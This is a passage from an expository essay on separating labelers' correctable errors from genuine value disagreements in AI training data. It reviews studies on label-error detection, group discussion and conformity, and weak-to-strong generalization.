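Both explanations predict exactly the labels the 30 gave, so the last ratio is 1. A researcher who thought a shared bias was three times as likely as a shared value before seeing the labels should still think so afterward, and a million more labels of the same kind would not change this. The labels also fit other explanations. For example, 12 of the 30 may hold the false belief while 18 hold the different value, or the 70 may be the ones with a false belief.

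New kinds of cases would help somewhat. The researcher could add stories in which a kind lie clearly hurts someone. If the 30 call these lies wrong, their verdicts depend on harm, though the labels still don't show how much harm they expected from the original lies. If they call these lies acceptable too, it is more likely that they share a value. But they may instead disbelieve the story, as many readers refused to believe that Mark and Julie's incest was harmless.

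### Simplicity does not pick the right explanation

The same problem arises whenever someone tries to work out what people value from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behavior, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the complete list of what the person does in every situation, then

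p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behavior, π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So even if a developer knew how the 30 labelers would answer every possible case, their answers alone would not rule out any set of values.

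Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. To apply their argument to the 30 labelers, we compare explanations such as these.

| Explanation | What the 30 value | How they get from values to labels |
|---|---|---|
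| Different values | Kindness above honesty | They judge accurately |
| Shared bias | The same things as the 70 | They underestimate how often kind lies hurt people |
| Indifference | Nothing | They give these labels regardless |
| Perfect success | Giving exactly these labels | They always do what they value most |
| Perfect failure | Giving any labels except these | They always do what they value least |

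The last three explanations are absurd, but they are among the simplest possible, because each needs only a copy of the behavior and a short instruction. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations must be longer, but they don't prove it.

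They do prove a related result, that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites. If you reverse all the values in the true explanation and change the planner to pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was true.

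One could object that nobody seriously believes labelers always do what they value least. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behavior alone. Such assumptions would rule out the last three rows of the table. They help less with the first two, since valuing kindness above honesty and being wrong about what hurts people are both quite normal.

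### The missing model of mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from this table roughly what the person wants, and he thinks it remains wide open.

Training a system to predict labels more accurately won't teach it which labels are mistakes, because matching a mistaken answer counts as much toward accuracy as matching a considered one. Even a perfect model of a labeler would give the labeler's own answers, including the mistakes. To do better than the labeler, a system also needs a model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to specify which answers to discard.

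Some methods already contain a very simple model of mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models assumes that labelers usually choose the answer they value more and sometimes err at random. A reward model trained only on the 30 labelers' choices would therefore score kind lies as something they approve of. Given the choices of all 100 labelers, the Dawid-Skene method would instead rate the 30 as bad at recognizing wrong acts. Each conclusion comes from the method's assumption about error, and the labels don't favor either one.

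Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can work in a narrow domain where people act fairly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would work for designing a city or setting good policies. Such a model may work for labels of whether a chatbot's answer contains an insult, but probably not for labels that require weighing kindness against honesty.

Finding correctable errors is easier than the task Christiano describes. His imaginary table would include what each labeler would say after rereading the case or learning a relevant fact, so a developer could look up which labels each labeler would withdraw. The developer would still have to decide which observations count as learning the facts and which as pressure or persuasion, but would not need a complete theory of human irrationality. Ordinary labels contain very little of this table, since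 they usually record one answer under one set of conditions.

Information about how people reach their choices can also narrow the possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a strong hand instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confident play that his hand is better. Both explanations predict the same call, but anyone who could see which calculation she made would know what she wanted. Similarly, a developer could ask labelers for their reasons or find out which parts of a text they relied on. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the observer interprets the steps correctly.

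### Contradictions between labels

Developers often look for errors in the labels they already have, and contradictions are the easiest sign to check. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a collection of comparisons in which each answer also has a quality rating of good, normal or bad. The paper counts a comparison as an annotation error if the preferred answer has a lower rating than the rejected one, which occurred in less than 0.1% of the data. It treats other differences, such as whether the rejected answer is normal or bad, as subjective disagreement.

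The 0.1% does not measure how often labelers make mistakes. For the general data, GPT-4o supplied the quality ratings and people corrected some of them, so a contradiction could just mean that GPT-4o's ratings conflicted with someone's choice of the better answer. The three ratings are also broad, so a mistaken choice between two good answers would not produce a contradiction. The 30 labelers who accept kind lies never contradict themselves, whether or not they hold a false belief.

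### Labelers with predictable views

Another approach is to check whether a labeler's differences from others follow a pattern. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained labelers had marked for moral themes such as care, fairness and purity. It compared a standard language model with one that had an extra layer of settings for each labeler. The extra layer raised the average F1 score for predicting individual labels from 0.63 to 0.73. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.

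This is good evidence that much of the disagreement is not random. It doesn't show that the labelers have different values, because a labeler who misunderstands what "purity" means will also make predictable choices. Ren and colleagues describe what their model learns as both "biases" and "perspectives", and its predictions would be equally good in either case. Also, the task was to identify the moral themes in a tweet, and people can disagree about those even if they would judge the same act alike.

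Models of individual labelers aren't always good at finding disagreements, either. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which values, such as achievement or personal security, each of four labelers would see behind an argument. They used differences between the predictions to flag arguments on which the labelers would disagree. This method's F1 scores were between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than the 0.51 from random guessing. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.80. Predicting disagreement could help a developer decide where to collect more labels, but it doesn't show the cause, because a confusing sentence can lead to disagreement as predictably as a conflict of values can.

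Researchers also sort labels into groups that seem to share values. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group them by similar written reasons, by matches to an established list of values, or by the labelers' social backgrounds. They acknowledge that background is only a proxy for values. It can be a poor one, because people with similar backgrounds often share factual beliefs too. For example, a correlation between politics and labels could reflect liberals' and conservatives' different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm. Written reasons are more informative, but grouping similar ones doesn't show whether they are true. Labelers who all wrote that well-meant lies never hurt anyone would form a group even if they were mistaken.

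### What labelers highlight

The most direct of these tests uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three labelers marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that labelers split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the contested posts in its test set, and suggests that they draw the line between the two in different places. But "offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", so labelers who carelessly chose a label one step away from the right one would also often produce disagreements involving "offensive".

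The highlighted words provide a better test. If disagreements come from misreading, labelers who disagree should tend to highlight different words. The study measures overlap by dividing the number of words both labelers highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. If one person highlights four words and another five, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", the average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). The overlap was above 0.5 in 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

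These results make it unlikely that most of the disagreements came from people who clicked without reading or looked at different parts of the post. Inattention could still explain some of them, since about 27% of the pairs who disagreed had an overlap below 0.3. The comparison with pairs who agreed is also limited, because those pairs come from the same contested posts. If two labelers misread a post and the third was right, the two who misread it would still count as an agreeing pair in the 0.568.

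Two people can also highlight the same word but understand it differently. If a post contains a slur, nearly everyone will highlight it, including a labeler who doesn't realize that the writer belongs to the group it insults and is using it affectionately. That labeler may withdraw the label on learning who wrote the post, so it would be a correctable error. Others may know who wrote it and still think that nobody should use the word, which would be a value disagreement. The highlights would look the same in both cases.

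## Do second looks, explanations and discussion separate error from value?

If a labeler marks an affectionate use of a slur as hateful, asking him for his reason and later asking whether he still accepts it would probably show whether he misunderstood the post. Researchers have tested this approach, and a related one in which labelers argue with each other, mostly on questions that have little to do with morality. The results are still useful, because a method that is bad at finding errors in simpler tasks is unlikely to do better with moral ones.

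### Explaining a label and judging it a month later

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four labelers decide whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. This task, called natural language inference, involves no moral judgment. The pairs came from a collection of cases on which earlier labelers had disagreed. The four labelers could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 explanations in all.

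At least a month later, the same four people saw every explanation for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. This comes close to judging error by the labeler's own standard.

In one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, according to the first sentence, and preprints can cost as much as $5, according to the second. One labeler called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. On the second look, that labeler rejected the explanation, presumably after noticing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three labelers accepted it, so a vote among those three would have kept a label that the first labeler no longer defended.

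The labelers originally gave 878 labels, counting each label once per pair. They withdrew 129 of these, about 15%, as errors, leaving 749. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. That is more than the 129 withdrawn labels, so it probably includes pairs where someone rejected one explanation for a label but the label was kept because of another.

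The 15% may include some labels that were not errors. Because of occasion noise, some people might have accepted their own explanation again if asked a third time. They also saw the other labelers' explanations while judging their own, so some may have yielded to a persuasive argument or because they were outnumbered. A person can also reject an explanation as badly put while still thinking the label is right. A developer using this method on moral labels should therefore ask about the label as well as the explanation.

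### Finding the errors without asking the author

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether anyone else could find the labels that annotators had given and later rejected. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspect. Average precision, which has a maximum of 100, is higher when the errors are nearer the top of the ranking.

| How the labels were ranked | Errors among the 100 most suspect | Average precision |
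|---|---|---|
| At random | about 15 | 14.7 |
| Datamaps, the best statistical method | about 24 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 46 | 31.3 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 35 | 32.5 |
| Fewest votes from the four labelers | 42 | 40.8 |
| Fewest approvals from the other labelers | 47 | 46.5 |

Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigned low probability during training. Datamaps had no access to the explanations, which GPT-4 and the other labelers could read, so the comparison partly reflects how much the explanations help. Ranking by the four labelers' votes and using Datamaps to break ties gave the highest average precision, 50.4. Models newer than GPT-4 may do better.

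Even the other labelers' list of the 100 most suspect labels contained more sound labels (53) than errors (47). Each list from GPT-4 or from people had at most 11 sound labels on pairs with a single valid answer, so at least 42 of the other labelers' sound labels were on pairs where more than one label had survived. A developer who deleted the whole list would have removed 47 errors and at least 42 legitimate alternatives worth keeping.

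### Language models as authors and judges

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the labelers with four open language models on the same 500 pairs. This study is also about inference between sentences, not morality. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored them from 0 to 1 for how well they supported the label. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

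The models generated explanations for almost every possible label, about three labels per pair compared with the labelers' 1.76, so finding errors depended almost entirely on the scoring. The best setup, in which a large model was given all four models' explanations, reached an average precision of 26.8, better than Datamaps but worse than GPT-4 with human-written explanations. The small models did little better than chance.

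Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing errors produces better training data. They trained small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers had divided over other sentence pairs. Removing the labels that people had rejected on their second look lowered one model's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.55, while removing the labels that the language models rejected raised it to between 0.59 and 0.64. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is useful in practice. It doesn't show that language models recognize errors better than the people who made them, because the crowdworkers never took a second look. Their answers presumably contain uncorrected mistakes, and a model trained on corrected labels may score lower for not reproducing those mistakes. Both kinds of removal also made the same model less accurate at predicting the exact share of crowdworkers who gave each answer.

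A language model can judge that a reason is weak, but it can't withdraw a label for the person who gave it. If the model gives an unusual moral view a low score, it may have found an error or may be unfamiliar with the view. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could exclude minority perspectives, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review.

Simulating a discussion between labelers is no easier. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models debated each case, starting from the labels that two experts had given. The debates reached the experts' eventual consensus in 52.1% of cases, or 47.6% when the models had personas. Debates still unresolved after ten rounds counted as failures.

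### What discussion settles

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers discuss their labels. In the more objective of two tasks, the workers followed written rules to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. In the more subjective one, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without being given a definition of sarcasm.

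Workers first labeled cases alone. They then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and discussed the case in two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the original labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same original label. Some groups lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed.

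Workers said they reached agreement when someone pointed out a missed detail, exposed a false assumption or clarified the task. Rereading the written definition helped with the sentences about places. These are the kinds of corrections a developer would hope for. When disagreements remained, workers often attributed them to the lack of a clear definition or to valid differences in interpretation, but some said that group members had hardly talked.

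The reasons workers gave after discussion also helped predict whether a group would agree. If everyone in a group said that the answer depended on personal taste, the estimated odds of resolving the case were about a ninth as high as if nobody did. The odds were about a quarter as high if everyone gave either unclear definitions or evidence on both sides as a reason. Workers may have chosen these reasons partly because the discussion was going badly, so the figures don't show that the reasons prevented agreement. After accounting for the reasons, Schaekermann and colleagues found that the sarcasm cases were slightly more likely to be resolved, but the difference was not significant.

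An unresolved disagreement is not necessarily a disagreement about values. Two people may keep disagreeing about whether a review is sarcastic only because they use the word "sarcasm" differently. Moral labelers may likewise use "harmful" differently.

For 25 of the sentences about places, the researchers knew the correct answer. Workers' labels were significantly more accurate after discussion. Workers who only reconsidered their answers did not improve detectably, nor did those who saw that others disagreed but could not discuss it. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that a labeler often needs someone else to point out what they missed.

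### More context or a new rule?

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to predict which cases need more information and which need discussion. Crowdworkers rated the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments by marking a range on a scale instead of a single point. Wide ranges suggest that a comment is ambiguous, while narrow ranges in different places suggest that labelers are sure of their answers but disagree. To reduce ambiguity, Chen and Zhang showed labelers the comment that each one was replying to. To address disagreement, they had a separate group discuss the case and write a guideline for future labelers.

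Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% among the most ambiguous 10% of comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed 10%. Each group contained only about five comments, and the reductions may be exaggerated, because cases chosen for extreme scores tend to have less extreme ones when measured again. That effect probably doesn't fully explain the reductions, since only context made a significant difference in the first group and only the guidelines did in the second.

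Chen and Zhang found that giving context for every comment reduced ambiguity but raised disagreement by 3.54%, though the increase was not significant by their threshold. Perhaps some labelers had been unsure what a comment meant and, once they understood it, confidently reached opposite verdicts. If so, the context removed a source of error and revealed a value disagreement. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving context only for the most ambiguous comments and guidelines only for the most disputed ones, average ambiguity and disagreement across all 50 comments fell, but not significantly.

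These results don't show anyone correcting a mistake, because new workers rated the comments each time. People may also agree only because they are following a guideline. Under one of the toxicity guidelines, statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. A labeler could follow this rule while privately thinking it wrong, which would hide a value disagreement from a company that wants labelers' own views.

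Newer work uses discussion in tasks closer to moral labeling. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people who labeled anti-autistic language met to discuss the task. They learned how their peers approached it, became more aware of their own biases, and changed their minds about which labels the task should offer. This suggests that some apparent disagreements about harm come from the answer options, but the finding is qualitative, so it can't show how many. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) replaces a live group with a Socratic language model. That could make discussion cheaper, but the model's questions could push every labeler in the same direction.

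### Five checks in order

A developer could combine these methods with the experiments on facts, wording, order and repetition. Suppose labelers disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on avoiding overdoses is harmful. The developer could work through the following steps with each labeler.

| Step | What the developer does | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the reading of the question | Asks what the labeler takes "harmful" to mean, and separates danger from offense | Differences between people answering different questions |
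| 2. Correct the facts | Has the labeler reread the exchange and shows evidence on whether such advice increases drug use | Misreadings, lapses of attention and false beliefs |
| 3. Reverse order and wording | Presents the cases in another order and asks how harmless the advice is | Order effects and framing effects |
| 4. Repeat after a delay | Asks again some weeks later, among other cases | Occasion noise and many non-attitudes |
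| 5. Exchange reasons | Shows arguments from people who disagree, then asks for a private final label | Errors due to considerations the labeler had overlooked |

The order matters because each step makes the next one easier to interpret. Evidence about drug use won't help a labeler who thinks the question is whether the advice would upset someone. Discussion comes last because a labeler can't forget what other people said, so later labels aren't independent.

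The repeat in step 4 also provides a baseline. Suppose 14 labels in 100 reverse when people simply answer again, and 20 in 100 reverse after a discussion. The discussion then explains only about 6 of those 20 reversals. Without the repeat, a developer might treat all 20 as corrected errors.

At step 1, a developer may define the question too strictly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how UCLA researchers, wanting consistent labels for television violence, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Their labelers agreed with each other, but few viewers would have agreed with the labels. Similarly, if a company defines "harmful" so strictly that only one answer is possible, its labelers will agree because the definition leaves no room for judgment.

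Someone who gives two different answers at step 3 and sees no reason to prefer either may have no settled view. The developer should record that instead of forcing a choice.

The whole procedure would take a lot of labor. In the sentence-inference study, each of the four labelers spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of work per sentence pair. A company with hundreds of thousands of comparisons could afford to run the five steps only on a sample, which it could use to estimate how common each kind of error is.

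That sample should include cases on which labelers agreed. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two labelers agreed on 511 of 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety. Two of the researchers then reviewed those 511 posts against the guidelines and changed 120 of the labels, or 23.5%. Checking only disagreements would have missed all 120. The original labelers might not have withdrawn these labels themselves, since the reviewers were applying written rules and may have leaned toward the first reviewer's proposals.

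If one labeler still says "harmful" after all five steps and another still says "harmless", this is good evidence that they disagree about values. It isn't proof, because the labels may still depend on a belief nobody checked, such as how likely a teenager is to see the advice, or one of the labelers may have rejected the evidence at step 2.

### Why a changed label may not have been an error

A more serious objection is that a label can change without an error being corrected. Suppose a labeler drops "harmful" after talking to two people who chose "harmless". They may have told her something true that she had overlooked, but she may also have wanted to avoid standing out or been tired of the subject. A developer who counts every change as a corrected error will overstate how much disagreement comes from mistakes and erase some people's values from the labels.

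People conform on moral questions. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) cites several studies in which people shifted their moral judgments after reading how a group had supposedly answered. It also describes a new experiment, run over video with 120 adults. Some answered moral dilemmas alone, while others answered after four actors who, on the key dilemmas, all gave the answer that most people in earlier research had rejected. *Moral conformity in a digital world* reports that people in video meetings tend to follow the group on dilemmas about sacrificing someone.

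Conformity might also favor one side of a moral disagreement. *Moral conformity in a digital world* cites evidence that people follow a majority that judges by moral rules, but not one that judges by consequences. If this holds for labeling, discussion would move more labelers toward the rule-based verdict than away from it. Agreement would appear to grow, but the labels would share a bias that was absent from the original ones. The paper also describes an experiment in which people conformed less on moral norms than on norms of etiquette or decency, so moral labels may be harder to shift than results from other tasks suggest.

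Schaekermann and colleagues looked for drift toward the majority in groups where two people faced one dissenter. About half of the discussions ended with everyone accepting the majority's label, which they interpreted as evidence against groupthink. But the other half included unresolved cases as well as wins for the dissenter. If 50 of 100 groups adopted the majority's label, 40 stayed divided and 10 adopted the dissenter's, the result would still count as evidence against groupthink, even though the majority won five times as often as the dissenter. The study also offered workers a bonus if everyone in the group gave the correct answer, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to join the others.

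Complete agreement after discussion does not show that a question had a clear answer. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, three sleep technologists met in person to discuss 30 disputed recordings. They could declare a case irresolvable but reached unanimous decisions on all 30. The final decisions matched one technologist's original labels barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.02, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). That technologist may have repeatedly been wrong or repeatedly given in to the others. The researchers also point out that some recordings capture a gradual change between two stages of sleep, so perhaps neither label was simply right.

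A bad argument can persuade people even without group pressure. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence said that someone had lived in a place, then showed them written arguments against their answers. In an early version, nearly as many people gave up a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. The researchers could tell the two kinds of change apart only because they knew the right answers. With moral labels, both would look like a labeler learning something.

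Drapeau and colleagues selected workers whose explanations scored as more complex on a readability test. Accuracy rose from 58% to 78% when workers saw arguments from this group. The same filter would be risky for moral labels, because it might select educated people who write well, and their values may differ from those of the people it excludes.

Fatigue is harder to spot, since a tired labeler may accept the other side's answer just to finish. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks for this reason. People also drop out of long procedures. In the 2018 discussion experiment, 78.2% of participants completed all four stages, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. If people who dislike arguing drop out before the discussion, the remaining labels come from the people most willing to argue.

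A labeler's values may also change without error or pressure, for example after she hears a moving account of someone who survived an overdose. In that case, her old label accurately expressed her earlier values.

### How well do the safeguards work?

The easiest way to reduce conformity is to have labelers answer privately. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* describes evidence that people change the moral judgments they present in public. In one study that Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues review, people conformed when they answered aloud after others, but not when they read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. But the studies with written group results also found conformity, so privacy doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. Developers should also avoid telling labelers how many people chose each answer. They could instead show one argument for each side,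 whatever the size of the majority.

The evidence for balanced arguments is weaker. In a preliminary test on a factual question, Drapeau and colleagues showed workers an argument for each side before they answered, and the workers were no more likely to choose correctly. This suggests that balance alone doesn't help people recognize the better argument, but it doesn't show whether balance makes one-sided persuasion less likely, which is the main reason to use it for moral labels. The option to answer "irresolvable" lets dissenters end a discussion without agreeing, but the sleep technologists' results show that people may never use it.

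A later private re-check should catch some label changes caused by group pressure. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* notes that majority pressure often produces superficial and temporary changes, at least on matters that people care little about. If a labeler switches to "harmless" during a discussion and privately returns to "harmful" a month later, she was probably going along with the group. To separate this from ordinary inconsistency, the developer would need a comparison group that answers at the same times but has no discussion. This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't measure how often labelers return to their original moral labels.

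A change that lasts may still come from a bad argument, so the developer should also ask the labeler what changed her mind. If she says that such advice reduces deaths, the developer can check whether it does. If she says that she now cares more about people who use drugs, she has given no factual claim to check, and the change isn't evidence that her first label was a mistake.

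## How much labeler error can a stronger model correct?

Checking labels with the people who gave them is slow, so a developer can do it only for a sample. The rest go into training uncorrected. A strong model may end up more accurate than those labels, but how much more depends on the kind of mistakes they contain, and labels with fewer errors can even be worse for training than labels with more.

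### Why a student can beat its labels

A student model can be more accurate than its labels if it has already learned something about the task and does not copy all of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It investigates complementary knowledge as a possible explanation, meaning that each model gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bad behavior may likewise identify cruelty in a case that a tired labeler marked "acceptable".

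Copying the supervisor's errors is harder to avoid. Burns and colleagues note that a student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of 0. Their students trained briefly on limited data but still tended to agree with the weak supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. On the comparisons used for ChatGPT, students much stronger than their supervisor often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR there and 15 on the language tasks, but a developer needs correct labels to find that point.

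To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues trained students partly on their own answers:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own prediction counts as 0 or 1, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the weak label gives "harmful" a probability of 0.9 but the student classifies the answer as harmless. The target is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, so training favors the student's prediction over the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a similar method in which the student trains on its own label when it predicts that it can answer correctly and on a weak label otherwise.

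Both methods help only where the student's answer is better than the label. Burns and colleagues also set the cutoff between 0 and 1 so that half the cases fell on each side, which suited their balanced data sets. With moral labels, a developer would first have to estimate what share of the acts are wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of mistake matters when the number of mistakes stays the same. They first used science questions to train simple students that only put weights on features taken from inside a language model. The weak supervisors could use some of these features and the students could use all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as accurate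 as the supervisors', the students did much better than their labels. In a third version, the researchers took labels from a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some at random. The students recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, so they had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

The researchers then flipped labels in ordinary language data sets. They kept the error rate equal to a real weak model's but varied which labels they flipped. Each pattern of flips resembles a fault that moral labels might have.

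| Labels that Burns and colleagues flipped | A similar fault in moral labels |
|---|---|
| Random ones | Misclicks |
| Those on the longest texts | Skimming long conversations |
| Those on the shortest texts | Guessing at missing context |
| Those a well-trained strong model was least sure of | Mistakes on hard cases |
| Those a well-trained strong model was most confidently right about | A common false belief about something the model knows |

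Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these label sets, although all had the same accuracy. When the errors were on the longest texts, students quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's label to the question, which made the label trivially easy to copy. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. For students that also trained on their own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

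The ethics data sets in the main experiment covered justice, duties, virtues and well-being. Burns and colleagues hid the names of the data sets in their graphs for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how well students corrected errors on the ethics data sets.

Later methods have recovered much more of the gap. For example, Wen and colleagues' AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat comparisons. Systematic errors remain a concern, however. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning which weak labels to trust, cites theoretical work in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

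### Three sets of labels, each 20% wrong

Suppose labelers judge 1,000 everyday disputes and 200 of their labels are correctable errors, so their accuracy is 80%. Suppose also that a model trained on corrected labels would get every new case right. PGR is then the student's percentage accuracy minus 80, divided by 20.

In one set of labels, the errors are random slips. If each label has an 80% chance of being right, the majority label is right 94% of the time across five similar cases and almost 99% of the time across eleven. The slips also contain no pattern that a student could carry over to new cases, so a student that has seen enough similar cases can learn the correct rule and reach a PGR close to 1.

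In another set, a fifth of the cases are worded in terms of what people stand to lose, and the labelers get all of these wrong and everything else right. A student that learns the labelers' reaction to this wording will be right on 80% of new cases, for a PGR of 0, and more labels of the same kind will not help. If the loss wording is spread evenly over the different kinds of dispute, a student that ignores it would find four right labels for every wrong one in each kind and could reach a PGR of 1.

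In the last set, 100 errors come from the loss wording and 100 are random. A student that learns the wording effect removes only the random errors and reaches 90% accuracy.

| Source of the errors | PGR if the student ignores the wording | PGR if it learns the labelers' reaction to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Near 1 | Near 1 (no reaction to learn) |
| Every loss-framed case | Near 1 | 0 |
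| Half of each | Near 1 | 0.5 |

Real framing effects are usually weaker than this. Suppose 80% of labels are right under one wording, and a second wording shifts labels toward the wrong answer by the corrected average effect from McDonald and colleagues' experiments (d = 0.22). About 73% of labels will then be right under the second wording. The right answer has a majority under both wordings, so even a student that learns the framing effect perfectly can give the right verdict both times. On evenly divided cases, however, the wording could reverse the verdict.

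A reward model would keep some of the bias even when the majority is right, because its scores depend on the size of the majority. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting lead for the right answer is ln(80/20), about 1.4, under the first wording and ln(73/27), about 1.0, under the second. That difference could change which of several answers scores highest.

### Inattention, order, wording and false beliefs

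Errors from inattention come closest to being random. When people answer at random, their errors follow no pattern, so a student with enough similar cases can correct nearly all of them. The student will do worse if the inattention has a visible cause. Labelers who skim long conversations, for example, make more mistakes on them, and a student can easily learn to repeat those mistakes when a conversation is long.

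The student usually cannot detect order effects, because it sees each case without the ones that labelers read before it. If the developer shuffles the cases for each labeler, the student learns an average over the different orders. With an even mix, it would rate Switch, the boxcar case, about 3.7, halfway between Schwitzgebel and Cushman's averages for people who read it first (3.2) and second (4.2). That rating no longer depends on the order, but it is correct only if the two orders bias ratings equally in opposite directions. If every labeler reads the harsher case first, the student learns 4.2.

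Errors caused by wording are harder to correct, because the student reads the same words as the labelers. A developer could train the student to give the same verdict on two wordings of one case. Burns and colleagues tried a more general version, rewarding students for answering rephrased questions consistently, and found no improvement on the data sets they selected. But their labels came from small models, and they did not choose the rephrasings to counter a known framing effect, so the method might still work on labels from people.

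A false belief that most labelers share is the hardest error to remove. Rewording and reordering usually don't remove it, and it affects every case on a topic. If most labelers mark advice on avoiding overdoses as harmful because they think it increases drug use, a stronger model trained on their labels can fit them by learning that such advice is harmful. The model's training data may include research that contradicts the belief, but the labels don't show that the labelers would want the model to use that research. If only 30 of 100 labelers hold the belief, the other 70 can outvote them, although the 30 will still lower the score a reward model gives the advice.

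### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on the student's error. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's scores and the correct scores. The misfit is the same kind of average, taken between the student's scores and the weak labels it trained on. Under certain assumptions,

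student's error ≤ weak labels' error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its labels by at least as much as it fails to fit them.

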